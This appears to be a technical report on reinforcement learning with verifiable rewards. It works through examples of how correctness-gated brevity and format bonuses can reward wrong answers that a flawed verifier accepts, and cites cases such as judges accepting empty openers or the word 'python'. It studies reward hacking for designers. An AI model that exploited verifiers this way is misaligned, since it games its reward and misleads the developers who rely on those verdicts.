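# Correctness-gated bonuses when the verifier accepts wrong answers

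## How training with checked answers and conditional bonuses works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use it mainly to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering questions in mathematics, science or programming. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Previously, developers had often trained a second model to predict which responses people would prefer, and used its score as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward to a verifiably correct answer and zero to any other.

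Many developers also give a smaller bonus for responses that are short or follow a required format. A common rule is to give the bonus only if the checker accepts the answer, so that a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. But checkers accept some wrong answers, and under this rule the bonus can go to a response that should have received no reward. The question is when the rule makes the checker's mistakes more damaging than they would be with no bonus, or with a bonus for every short response whether or not the checker accepts it.

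### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. In each training step, the policy samples a group of responses to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program or model called the verifier checks each response and returns a verdict V, which is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring responses in the group more likely and the others less likely.

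*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning model with which the company DeepSeek made this approach popular. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer where a rule could find it, such as in a box. For programming problems, a compiler could run the code against test cases. The correctness reward did not depend on the reasoning that came before the answer.

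DeepSeek's algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores a response only against the others in its group. If the G responses earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four in which the verifier accepts three responses and rejects one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted response therefore has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.577, and the rejected one has −0.75/0.433, or −1.732. Had the verifier accepted only one of the four, that one would have received +1.732, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all four verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

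GRPO raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each change. A KL penalty, with weight τ, discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. *DeepSeek-R1* set this weight to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model near a recent version of itself rather than the original.

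Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA on training with several rewards at once, considers two responses and two rewards worth 0 or 1 each. Total rewards of 0 and 1, of 0 and 2, and of 1 and 2 all give the same pair of advantages. (The paper's values are ±0.7071, not ±1, which corresponds to the sample standard deviation; the example above uses the population version.) The effect of a bonus in GRPO therefore depends on its size relative to the other reward differences in the group. Among later variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal.

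### Verifiers and their errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer-matching rules extract the final answer and compare it with a reference as text, a number or an algebraic expression. Program tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs. Model judges are language models that classify a response as right or wrong, usually with access to a reference answer.

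Each kind can accept a wrong answer, for a different reason.

An answer-matching rule may tolerate too much. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a rule that compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. Because a relative tolerance allows larger errors for larger numbers, the rule rejected every off-by-one answer when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

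A wrong program can pass its tests if none of them triggers the bug. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. A ChatGPT solution sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, a data type that does not keep their order. The program passed all the simple tests supplied with the task but failed an added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

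Language models used as judges can accept responses with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them.

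A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of a false negative in which an exact-match rule rejected the answer 0.028672 because it expected the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that the errors made by rules for matching mathematical answers are mostly false negatives, while model judges recognise more of the correct answers but are easier for a policy to fool.

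The false positive rate is the fraction of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the fraction of correct responses that it rejects. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, so it also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the policy answers 20% of questions correctly, the verifier accepts those 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, and the hacked share is 8/28, or about 29%. If the policy answers 80% correctly, the hacked share under the same verifier is 2/82, or about 2%. Published figures use different denominators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 33.6% false positives for a model judge, but that is a share of all 500 responses, right and wrong together, so the false positive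 rate as defined here must be higher.

The error rates also don't show whether the policy can learn to cause errors, which may matter more. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. With random noise, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is truly correct, so the policy cannot seek out errors. As long as the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, correct responses still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the noise weakens the training signal without reversing it. Systematic error depends on the question or on the response itself. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues altered an exact arithmetic checker so that it also accepted any response containing the word "python". A policy can learn to write "python" more often, which raises the verifier's false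 positive rate during training even though the verifier itself hasn't changed.

An exploit is a false positive that the policy can learn to produce repeatedly. Not every systematic error is an exploit, because the policy may never learn to use the error more often. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary programming tests that let bugs through. Such tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so the error does not average out as random noise does. Yet wrong programs did not take a growing share of the reward in Zhang's runs, which used small models and lasted a few hundred steps.

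### Bonuses for brevity and format

When training rewards only correctness, a correct answer that takes 50 tokens earns the same as one that takes 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. Reasoning models trained this way tend to write longer responses as training continues. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily longer throughout its training. Every token takes computing time and keeps the user waiting, so designers add a bonus for brevity or a penalty for length. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an account of training a large model, reports that a length penalty curbed the growth in tokens and improved generalization.

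Format bonuses make responses easier to read and check. DeepSeek rewarded its model for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags, so that a reader or a program could tell where the reasoning ended. The expected layout also helps an answer-matching rule find the answer, which it must do before checking it.

Let b be the score for such a property, between 0 and 1, and let α be the weight the designer gives it. Designers commonly combine b with the verdict in one of three ways.

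| Name | Reward | Accepted response earns | Rejected response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | V + αb | 1 + αb | αb |
| Gated bonus | V(1 + αb) | 1 + αb | 0 |
| Product reward | V·b | b | 0 |

*DeepSeek-R1* used the added form for format and weighted accuracy and format equally, so α was 1. Lee and colleagues included a gated bonus among the reward designs they compared. A correct response of ℓ tokens earned 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length, and an incorrect one earned no length bonus. In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a product whose second factor is high for a response well below the median length of the correct responses in its group, and zero at or above that median. A long correct answer therefore earns no more than a wrong one, whereas under the gated bonus an accepted answer always keeps its basic reward of 1.

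Many length penalties are equivalent to gated bonuses. The standard one, according to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), gives a correct response a reward of 1 − γℓ and an incorrect one 0, where γ is a small constant. If b = 1 − ℓ/L and γL < 1, the reward for a correct response equals (1 − γL)(1 + αb), with α = γL/(1 − γL). The constant factor 1 − γL cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves the gated bonus. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, uses a variant in which a successful attempt loses no reward for its first N tokens, then loses an amount that grows with the logarithm of the excess. *MiMo-V2.6* also deducts reward only from successful attempts, and measures their length against that of other successes in the same group.

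Designers usually gate a bonus on correctness because writing something short is much easier than solving the problem, and with an added bonus a short wrong answer still earns αb. Zheng and colleagues warn that a naive length penalty encourages short, incorrect responses that exploit it. *ERR+* (2026) gives the same reason for a partial gate, under which a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. More generally, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA say that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy tends to pursue the easy one even if the designer gives it a low weight. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook built around failed training runs, also uses a correctness gate once the policy has begun to game a reward with several parts.

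Papers do not fully agree about format rewards. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple added format rewards often gave the best results, and that more elaborate conditions could hurt accuracy. In its example, a limit of 70 characters after the final answer led to early collapse. This is stronger evidence against elaborate format rules than against making bonuses conditional on correctness.

### Acceptance is not correctness

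Papers on gated bonuses usually write their formulas with the words "if correct", but a training program can only use the verifier's verdict, V. In the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues give, the "correct" responses are those with an accuracy reward above zero. They describe their product reward as a mathematical safeguard against reward hacking, since incorrect responses receive nothing. However, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts counts as correct and can still earn the bonus.

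In a made-up example, the problem is 173 × 289 and the correct answer is 49,997. The verifier uses the tolerance Xin tested, one part in ten thousand, so it accepts any answer within about 5 of the correct one. Brevity is b = 1 − ℓ/1000, and the bonus is gated with α = 0.5.

| Response | Answer | Tokens | Correct | V | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication, line by line | 49,997 | 800 | yes | 1 | 1.10 |
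| 173 × 300 minus 173 × 11 | 49,997 | 200 | yes | 1 | 1.40 |
| A round figure with hardly any working | 50,000 | 100 | no | 1 | 1.45 |
| Long multiplication with a slip | 48,997 | 900 | no | 0 | 0 |

The gate withholds the bonus from the fourth response, as the designer intended, but gives the third the full bonus, making it the highest-scoring response in the group. Without any bonus, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 1 and 0, as in the group worked out earlier, and the round figure would have had the same advantage as the two correct answers. Zhang notes that when right and wrong programs both pass their tests, they earn identical rewards, which give GRPO no signal to distinguish them. The bonus adds a signal that, in this case, favours the wrong answer. In schemes that measure length against the group's accepted responses, the round figure would also lower the standard that the correct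 answers have to meet.

If the accepted wrong answer in this example had been long and rambling, the same bonus would have favoured the correct ones. The bonus's effect therefore depends largely on whether the wrong answers that verifiers accept are shorter or tidier than right ones, and on how readily a policy learns to produce them. Existing studies cover conditional bonuses and flawed verdicts separately. Zheng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues studied conditional bonuses but treated the verdict as the truth, whereas Egashira and colleagues and Zhang trained on flawed verdicts without a brevity bonus.

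## What an accepted wrong answer earns under different reward formulas

An incorrect answer that the verifier accepts earns 1 + αb whether the bonus is gated or added, even though the gated bonus in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), like the product reward of Zheng and colleagues, is meant only for correct answers.

Whether a gated bonus amplifies the verifier's errors therefore depends on the baseline. It raises the reward for an accepted wrong answer from 1 to 1 + αb compared with no bonus. That reward is the same with an added bonus, so switching from an added bonus to a gated one only removes the bonus from rejected answers. The calculations below are original to this report except where a source is cited, and their inputs are invented. No published study has measured these thresholds.

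### When an exploit pays better than an honest attempt

Suppose the policy can respond to a problem with an honest attempt to solve it, which the verifier accepts with probability p, or with an exploit, which the verifier accepts with probability s. Let b_honest and b_exploit be the bonus scores of the two kinds of response, and assume these scores do not depend on the verdict.

Under a gated bonus, an honest attempt earns p(1 + αb_honest) on average and an exploit earns s(1 + αb_exploit). The exploit earns more when s is greater than p(1 + αb_honest)/(1 + αb_exploit). The same comparison gives a threshold for each of the other formulas, and the table lists the thresholds for p = 0.6 and α = 0.5 in two cases. In the brevity case, honest attempts are long (b_honest = 0.2) and the exploit is as short as possible (b_exploit = 1). In the format case, honest attempts always follow the required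 format (b_honest = 1) and the exploit never does (b_exploit = 0).

| Reward | The exploit pays better when s exceeds | Brevity case | Format case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, V | p | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gated bonus, V(1 + αb) | p(1 + αb_honest)/(1 + αb_exploit) | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Added bonus, V + αb | p + α(b_honest − b_exploit) | 0.20 | 1.10 (never) |
| Product reward, V·b | p·b_honest/b_exploit | 0.12 | never |

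With no bonus, an exploit earns more reward on average than an honest attempt only if the verifier accepts it more often. A gated brevity bonus lowers the acceptance rate an exploit needs from 60% to 44%, so some exploits that would have earned less than honest attempts now earn more. A gated format bonus raises it to 90%. The bonus can discourage or encourage exploits, depending on whether honest attempts or exploits score higher on b.

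The added bonus moves the threshold in the same direction as the gated one, but further. The shift, measured as p minus the threshold, is α(b_exploit − b_honest) for the added bonus. For the gated bonus, it is this amount multiplied by p/(1 + αb_exploit), which is never more than 1. In the brevity case this factor is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, so the gate reduces the shift from 0.40 to 0.16. In the format case it is 0.6, and the shift, which is in the other direction, falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Gating therefore reduces the advantage that a brevity bonus gives exploits, but it also reduces the protection that a format bonus provides against badly formatted exploits.

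The difference is largest on hard problems. If p is only 0.1 and everything else in the brevity case stays the same, the gated threshold is 0.07 and the added one is −0.30. A negative threshold means that the short response earns more than an honest attempt even if the verifier always rejects it. Here it earns 0.5 for brevity alone, while an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, so any short wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt, even without exploiting the verifier. Designers use gates to prevent this failure, and the gate works because b lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the gated threshold from falling below p/(1 + α). With the weight of 0.3 that Lee and colleagues used, an exploit can earn more than honest attempts only if the verifier accepts it at least 77% as often as it accepts them.

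A designer can also compromise by giving rejected responses part of the bonus. If they get a quarter of it, the threshold in the brevity case is 0.40, much closer to the full gate's 0.44 than to the added bonus's 0.20.

These thresholds show which response earns more, but not by how much, and the size of the lead matters for exploits that nearly always work. If the verifier accepts the exploit every time (s = 1), the exploit earns 1.00 without a bonus and honest attempts earn 0.60, a lead of 0.40. In the brevity case, the gated bonus increases that lead to 0.84 (1.50 to 0.66), and the added bonus increases it to 0.80. The lead is slightly larger with the gate because honest attempts lose their bonus when they fail, and this exploit never fails.

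The gated bonus gives the exploit a larger lead than the added bonus does when b_honest(1 − p) exceeds b_exploit(1 − s), which here means when the verifier accepts the exploit more than 92% of the time. But this small difference disappears after GRPO's scaling. If the policy uses the two kinds of response equally often, the exploit's lead is 1.00 standard deviation with no bonus, 1.48 with the gated bonus and 1.51 with the added one. The gate therefore offers almost no protection against a brief exploit that the verifier always accepts, and either bonus makes that exploit considerably more attractive than correctness rewards alone would.

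### Multiplying the verdict by a second score

The product reward produces the largest shifts in the table. It is the limit of the gated bonus as α grows, because the 1s in (1 + αb_honest)/(1 + αb_exploit) become negligible and the ratio approaches b_honest/b_exploit. In the brevity case, an exploit needs to succeed only 12% of the time to match an honest attempt that succeeds 60% of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used a product reward to train models to fix bugs, write stories and solve arithmetic puzzles. The second factor came from a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish the policy's responses from demonstrations. They multiplied the factors partly because adding them would require a weight to balance the two, but the product formula still fixes a balance between them. Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward factors into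 the pass rate and an average of the discriminator's score. This factorization is exact if the average covers only the responses that pass, in which case doubling their average score raises the expected reward as much as doubling the pass rate.

This can work strongly against an exploit when the second score detects it. Suppose the policy solves a puzzle 20% of the time and has an exploit that always passes. A discriminator that cannot tell an honest solution from a demonstration gives it 0.5, and suppose it gives the exploit 0.05. With α = 1, the rewards are:

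| Reward | Honest attempt, on average | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Gated bonus | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Product reward | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Only the product makes honesty the higher-reward choice. Under the gated bonus, any accepted answer keeps its basic reward of 1, however low its second score, and honest attempts that fail lose the bonus they would have earned without the gate. Damani and colleagues make a similar argument for the product, comparing it with the sum on a task where the policy can tamper with the verifier.

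The same property makes the product reward dangerous when the second score measures something exploits do well, such as brevity. Before using a product reward, a designer needs some evidence that the second score tends to be low for exploits.

### Groups in which the verifier rejects some responses

Average rewards alone do not determine what GRPO reinforces, because each response's reward changes the advantages of all the others in its group. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) considers a reward with several parts, with the most weight on the correctness of the final answer. The paper derives an ordering of total rewards, but cautions that this ordering does not guarantee anything about the advantages of individual tokens after normalization.

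In this example, a group of eight responses contains two correct answers from honest attempts, two exploits that the verifier accepts, and four responses that it rejects. As before, α is 0.5 and the brevity scores are 0.2 for honest answers and 1 for exploits. The table gives each response's reward minus the group mean, which is the advantage before any division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Correct answer | Exploit | Rejected response |
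|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gated bonus | +0.45 | +0.85 | −0.65 |
| Added bonus, rejected responses long (b = 0.2) | +0.40 | +0.80 | −0.60 |
| Added bonus, rejected responses short (b = 1) | +0.20 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Product reward | −0.10 | +0.70 | −0.30 |

With no bonus, training pushes equally hard toward correct answers and exploits. With the gated bonus, a correct answer earns 1.1 and an exploit earns 1.5. The bonus raises the correct answer's reward by 0.1 but raises the mean by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65, so the correct answer's advantage falls. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this drop look larger. Both kinds of accepted answer start at +1.00, and the bonus moves correct answers to +0.68 and exploits to +1.28.

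An exploit earns 0.40 more than a correct answer under both the gated and the added bonus. An accepted response gets the same reward under either formula, so a gate cannot narrow this gap. The gate changes only the rewards of rejected responses. When those responses are short, the added bonus gives each of them 0.5, which raises the mean reward and reduces the advantage of correct answers to +0.20. The gate removes that bonus, which raises the advantage of correct answers to +0.45 and that of exploits by the same 0.25.

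The product reward gives correct answers a negative advantage in this group, so GRPO would make them less likely, even though the verifier accepted them and rejected half the group.

If the bonus is for a format that honest answers follow and exploits don't, the gated bonus has the opposite effect. Correct answers then earn 1.5, an advantage of +0.88, and exploits earn 1, an advantage of +0.38. Training still reinforces exploits because the verifier accepts them, but less than it would with no bonus.

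### Groups in which the verifier accepts every response

Suppose the group contains two correct answers and six exploits, and the verifier accepts all eight. Without a bonus, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group has no effect on training despite the verifier's six errors.

With a brevity bonus, correct answers earn 1.1 and exploits earn 1.5. The mean is 1.4, so the advantages are −0.3 for correct answers and +0.1 for exploits. The gated and added bonuses give identical results here because the verifier rejects no responses. The whole training signal comes from the bonus, which favours the exploits.

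Dividing these advantages by the standard deviation, 0.173, gives −1.73 and +0.58. In a group with no bonus where the verifier accepts six of eight responses, the two rejected responses also receive −1.73. GRPO therefore discourages the two correct answers as strongly as it would discourage two wrong answers in that group.

Reducing α does not help. When every verdict is 1, each reward is 1 + αb, and

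A_i = α(b_i − mean(b)) / (α · std(b)) = (b_i − mean(b)) / std(b)

so α cancels. A bonus with a weight of 0.005 produces the same advantages in this group as one with a weight of 0.5. In the group with four rejected responses, by contrast, a weight of 0.005 would have almost no effect, because the difference between accepted and rejected responses would dominate the standard deviation. A designer who keeps the bonus small so that correctness comes first gets that result only in groups with mixed verdicts.

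Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, noted this cancellation in a method that trains without reference answers. The method used a majority vote instead of a verifier, so a response earned 1 if it gave the most common answer in its group and −1 otherwise. Responses that agreed with the majority also received a small adjustment, based on how confident the model was or on how its uncertainty varied along the response. The weight was 0.1 and the adjustment could not exceed 0.05, far too little to reverse the gap of 2 between agreeing and disagreeing responses. But they found that the weight approximately cancels in a unanimous group. It usually doesn't cancel exactly, because implementations tend to add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If a group is unanimous and wrong, the adjustment determines which of the wrong responses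 training encourages.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for two wrong responses of different lengths, both subject to a length penalty. Their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the weight of the penalty and however small the difference in length. The same algebra applies to two accepted responses under a gated bonus, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is how training can collapse even when only correct answers earn a brevity bonus. An advantage in a group of G responses cannot exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 3.87 for a group of 16, so they overstate the problem when they describe the advantages as diverging at nearly equal lengths. The change in advantage per token of length does grow without limit. A policy whose accepted responses are all within five tokens of 400 is still pushed toward the shortest of them at full strength.

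Some variants of GRPO avoid the cancellation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the differences between the three methods to how they treat the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the unanimous group stay at −0.3 and +0.1, and reducing α to 0.005 shrinks them to −0.003 and +0.001. If DAPO filters out groups with equal verdicts, it drops the unanimous group and the bonus has no effect there. If it filters out groups with equal total rewards, the unanimous group stays in because the bonus makes its rewards unequal.

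The gate is most useful in groups where the verifier rejects every response. With a gated bonus, all rewards are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. An added bonus would still reward the shortest response, and dividing by the standard deviation would again cancel the bonus's weight. Unanimous rejection is common on hard problems early in training, when a policy that doesn't exploit the verifier rarely succeeds. Unanimous acceptance becomes common later, on problems where the policy has learned either to find the right answer or to exploit the verifier. The gate makes no difference in those groups.

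### Normalizing the verdict and the bonus separately

GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, normalizes the verdict and the bonus separately within the group, each with its own mean and standard deviation, before adding them together. The designer's weight multiplies the bonus after normalization, and a last step rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Liu and colleagues designed it to preserve distinctions that GRPO erases. In their two-response example, GRPO always gives ±0.71, while GDPO gives ±0.71 if the better response earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both.

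That distinction is useful if the response that earns both rewards is correct, but if the response is a short exploit, the same rule rewards it twice, once for being accepted by the verifier and once for being short.

Within one group, GDPO ranks and spaces responses as GRPO would with a bonus weight of α·σ_V/σ_B, where σ_V is the group's standard deviation for the verdict and σ_B is its standard deviation for the bonus score that each response receives. In the group with two correct answers, two exploits and four rejected responses, σ_V is 0.50 and σ_B for a gated bonus is 0.41, so the effective weight rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Before the batch step, correct answers receive +0.88, exploits +1.85 and rejected responses −1.36. Separate normalization therefore makes the bias toward exploits slightly worse here, with the push toward an exploit 2.1 times the push toward a correct answer, compared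 with 1.9 times under GRPO.

GDPO also ignores the size of the bonus scores. If correct answers had scored 0.02 for brevity and exploits 0.1, one-tenth of the original values, GDPO would have assigned the same advantages, while GRPO would have treated the two kinds of answer almost equally. A designer who wants to keep a bonus unimportant under GDPO has to reduce its weight, because scaling down its scores has no effect.

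When all verdicts agree, the weight α still scales the bonus's effect, which it does not under GRPO. In the group of two correct answers and six exploits, the normalized verdict is 0 for every answer, and the normalized bonus is −1.73 for each correct answer and +0.58 for each exploit. With α = 0.5, the bonus contributes −0.87 and +0.29, and with α = 0.05, it contributes −0.087 and +0.029. Under GRPO, the values would be −1.73 and +0.58 for either α.

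The two example groups also have equal influence under GRPO, because it scales both to the same standard deviation. Under GDPO with α = 0.5, the average squared advantage in the unanimous group is about an eighth of that in the mixed group. The batch step preserves this ratio because it divides the advantages in both groups by the same number. GDPO therefore limits the damage in groups where the verifier accepts everything, but slightly strengthens the bias in some groups with mixed verdicts.

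Liu and colleagues report better results with GDPO than with GRPO, but Verma's *What Broke & Why* reports four unsuccessful variants and concludes that designers should gate secondary rewards on correctness instead of normalizing them alongside it. Verma's evidence is weak, because one of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed. Gating is also compatible with separate normalization, and Liu and colleagues combine the two by gating the length reward.

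### When correct answers receive a negative advantage

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a correct answer can have a negative advantage even though it earns more than any rejected response. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) says that combining length penalties with group normalization may give negative advantages to correct answers of above-average length. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses. Three are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of 1 when only correctness counts. A length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer then has an advantage of −0.17, and training makes it less likely.

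That can happen with a perfect verifier, but exploits make it happen more easily. Let every accepted honest answer in a group earn R_honest, every exploit earn R_exploit and every rejected response earn 0. If the group has e exploits and r rejected responses, the honest answers fall below the mean when

e/(e + r) > R_honest/R_exploit

The number of honest answers cancels, leaving the fraction of the remaining responses that are exploits. Without a bonus, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition never holds. With the gated brevity bonus used above, it is 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, so correct answers lose out once exploits make up more than 73% of the other responses. With the product reward it is 0.20, which explains the negative value in the earlier table, where two of the six other responses, or a third, were exploits.

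Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, an account of building the Metis-1.6 language models, derives a similar condition for a reward based on median length. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median accepted answer in its group, and 1 − λ if it is longer. A rejected answer earns 0. Let a be the fraction of the group that the verifier accepts and q the fraction of accepted answers that are short enough to earn 1. The group's mean reward is

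a[q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = a[1 − λ(1 − q)]

A long accepted answer has a negative advantage when its reward, 1 − λ, is below that mean, which happens when

a > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

Vollmer's training runs used λ = 0.5. If half the accepted answers count as short, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, so in a group of 16, training begins to discourage long correct answers once the verifier accepts 11. Vollmer wrote the condition in terms of correct answers and presented it as a problem with easy prompts, after a model's scores on hard questions had dropped late in training.

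Accepted wrong answers also count toward a, so exploits can cause the same reversal even on a prompt that is not easy. Suppose 5 of 16 responses are correct, 6 are exploits shorter than any of the correct answers, and the verifier rejects the other 5. The verifier accepts 11 responses, and their median length is that of the sixth shortest, an exploit. The six exploits therefore earn 1 each, and the five correct answers earn 0.5 each. The mean reward is 8.5/16, or 0.53.

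| Situation | Correct answers | Exploits | Other rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects the exploits, median rule applies | +0.75 (short) or +0.25 (long) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Verifier accepts the exploits, no length rule | +0.31 | +0.31 | −0.69 |
| Verifier accepts the exploits, median rule applies | −0.03 | +0.47 | −0.53 |

The policy solves this problem only 31% of the time, yet every correct answer has a negative advantage. It took both the verifier's errors and the length rule to cause this. With an accurate verifier, even the longer correct answers would have had an advantage of +0.25. Without the length rule, the exploits would have reduced the push toward correct answers but not reversed it.

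Vollmer's solution was to raise any negative advantage of a "correct" response to zero. In this example, the correct answers would go from −0.03 to 0, while the exploits would stay at +0.47. This removes the direct push against correct answers but makes little difference when probability is moving toward exploits anyway.

The standard length penalty, which deducts γ for each token of an accepted answer, behaves similarly. *Think Dense, Not Long* derives the advantage of an accepted answer of ℓ tokens before division by the standard deviation. In the notation used here, with M for the mean length of accepted answers, it is

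A = (1 − a) − γ(ℓ − aM)

The formula can be rearranged as A = 1 − γℓ − a(1 − γM), so as long as γM is below 1, the advantage falls as the verifier accepts more of the group. Long correct answers are therefore most at risk of a negative advantage when acceptance is high, as Vollmer found for the median rule. The paper stresses the second term of the original formula, which compares ℓ with aM. Because aM is smaller than the mean length M, this term penalizes even answers of average length. According to the paper, this penalty should do the most harm when few answers are correct, but the first term is largest in those groups and more than offsets it when γM is below 1.

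Short exploits lower A by raising a and reducing M. Suppose the correct answers in the same group of 16 have 800 tokens, the exploits have 100, and γ is 0.0005. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.41 if the verifier rejects the exploits and +0.06 if it accepts them. The advantage stays positive because this penalty is milder than Vollmer's rule, which halves the reward of every answer above the median.

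*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight of the length penalty separately for each group so that no accepted answer has a negative advantage. It estimates a target length from the lengths of all responses and of accepted ones, and penalizes only accepted answers that exceed it. It then uses the largest weight that keeps the reward of the longest accepted answer at or above the group mean. This weight is proportional to the fraction of responses that the verifier rejects. When the verifier accepts the whole group, the weight is zero, so a small length bonus can't determine the advantages by itself.

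In groups with mixed verdicts, exploits can still distort the method through the target length. Suppose the rejected responses among the same 16 also have 800 tokens. If the verifier rejects the exploits, every accepted answer has 800 tokens, so the target is 800 and there is no penalty. The correct answers then have an advantage of +0.69 before scaling. If the verifier accepts the exploits, the lengths of accepted answers have a standard deviation of 349 tokens, slightly more than the whole group's 339, in which case Hu and colleagues' formula sets the target to the shortest length in the group, the exploits' 100 tokens. The largest permitted weight then reduces each correct answer's reward to 0.55, equal to the group mean. No accepted answer has a negative advantage, as intended, but the correct answers have an advantage of zero and the exploits have +0.45.

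## Theory of how accepted wrong answers spread during training

The calculations so far treated the responses in a group as fixed, but each training update changes which responses the policy samples next. Over many updates, accepted wrong answers can become more common, disappear, or keep a constant share of the responses the verifier accepts. The outcome depends first on whether the verifier errs at random or accepts the same wrong responses every time.

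### Random errors

If random errors have a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR, a wrong response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. The synthetic tests in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* used rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so correct responses earned 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The errors shrank the gap between them from 1 to 0.7. In general the gap is

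J = 1 − FPR − FNR

a quantity known as Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the part of the reward that both kinds of response share and leaves the original learning signal multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows over a whole training run. They model a policy as choosing among a few recurring ways of answering a prompt, some correct and some wrong. With GRPO's division included, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one correct and one wrong way of answering, the probability w of a wrong response changes at the rate

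dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, the policy only drifts at random, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. As long as J is positive, errors delay learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

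Their code-generation runs reproduced the change of direction at J = 0, but J does not fully explain the results. Gupta and Joshi point out that false positives did more harm than false negatives in those runs at equal J. They also point out that a Llama model in another study collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

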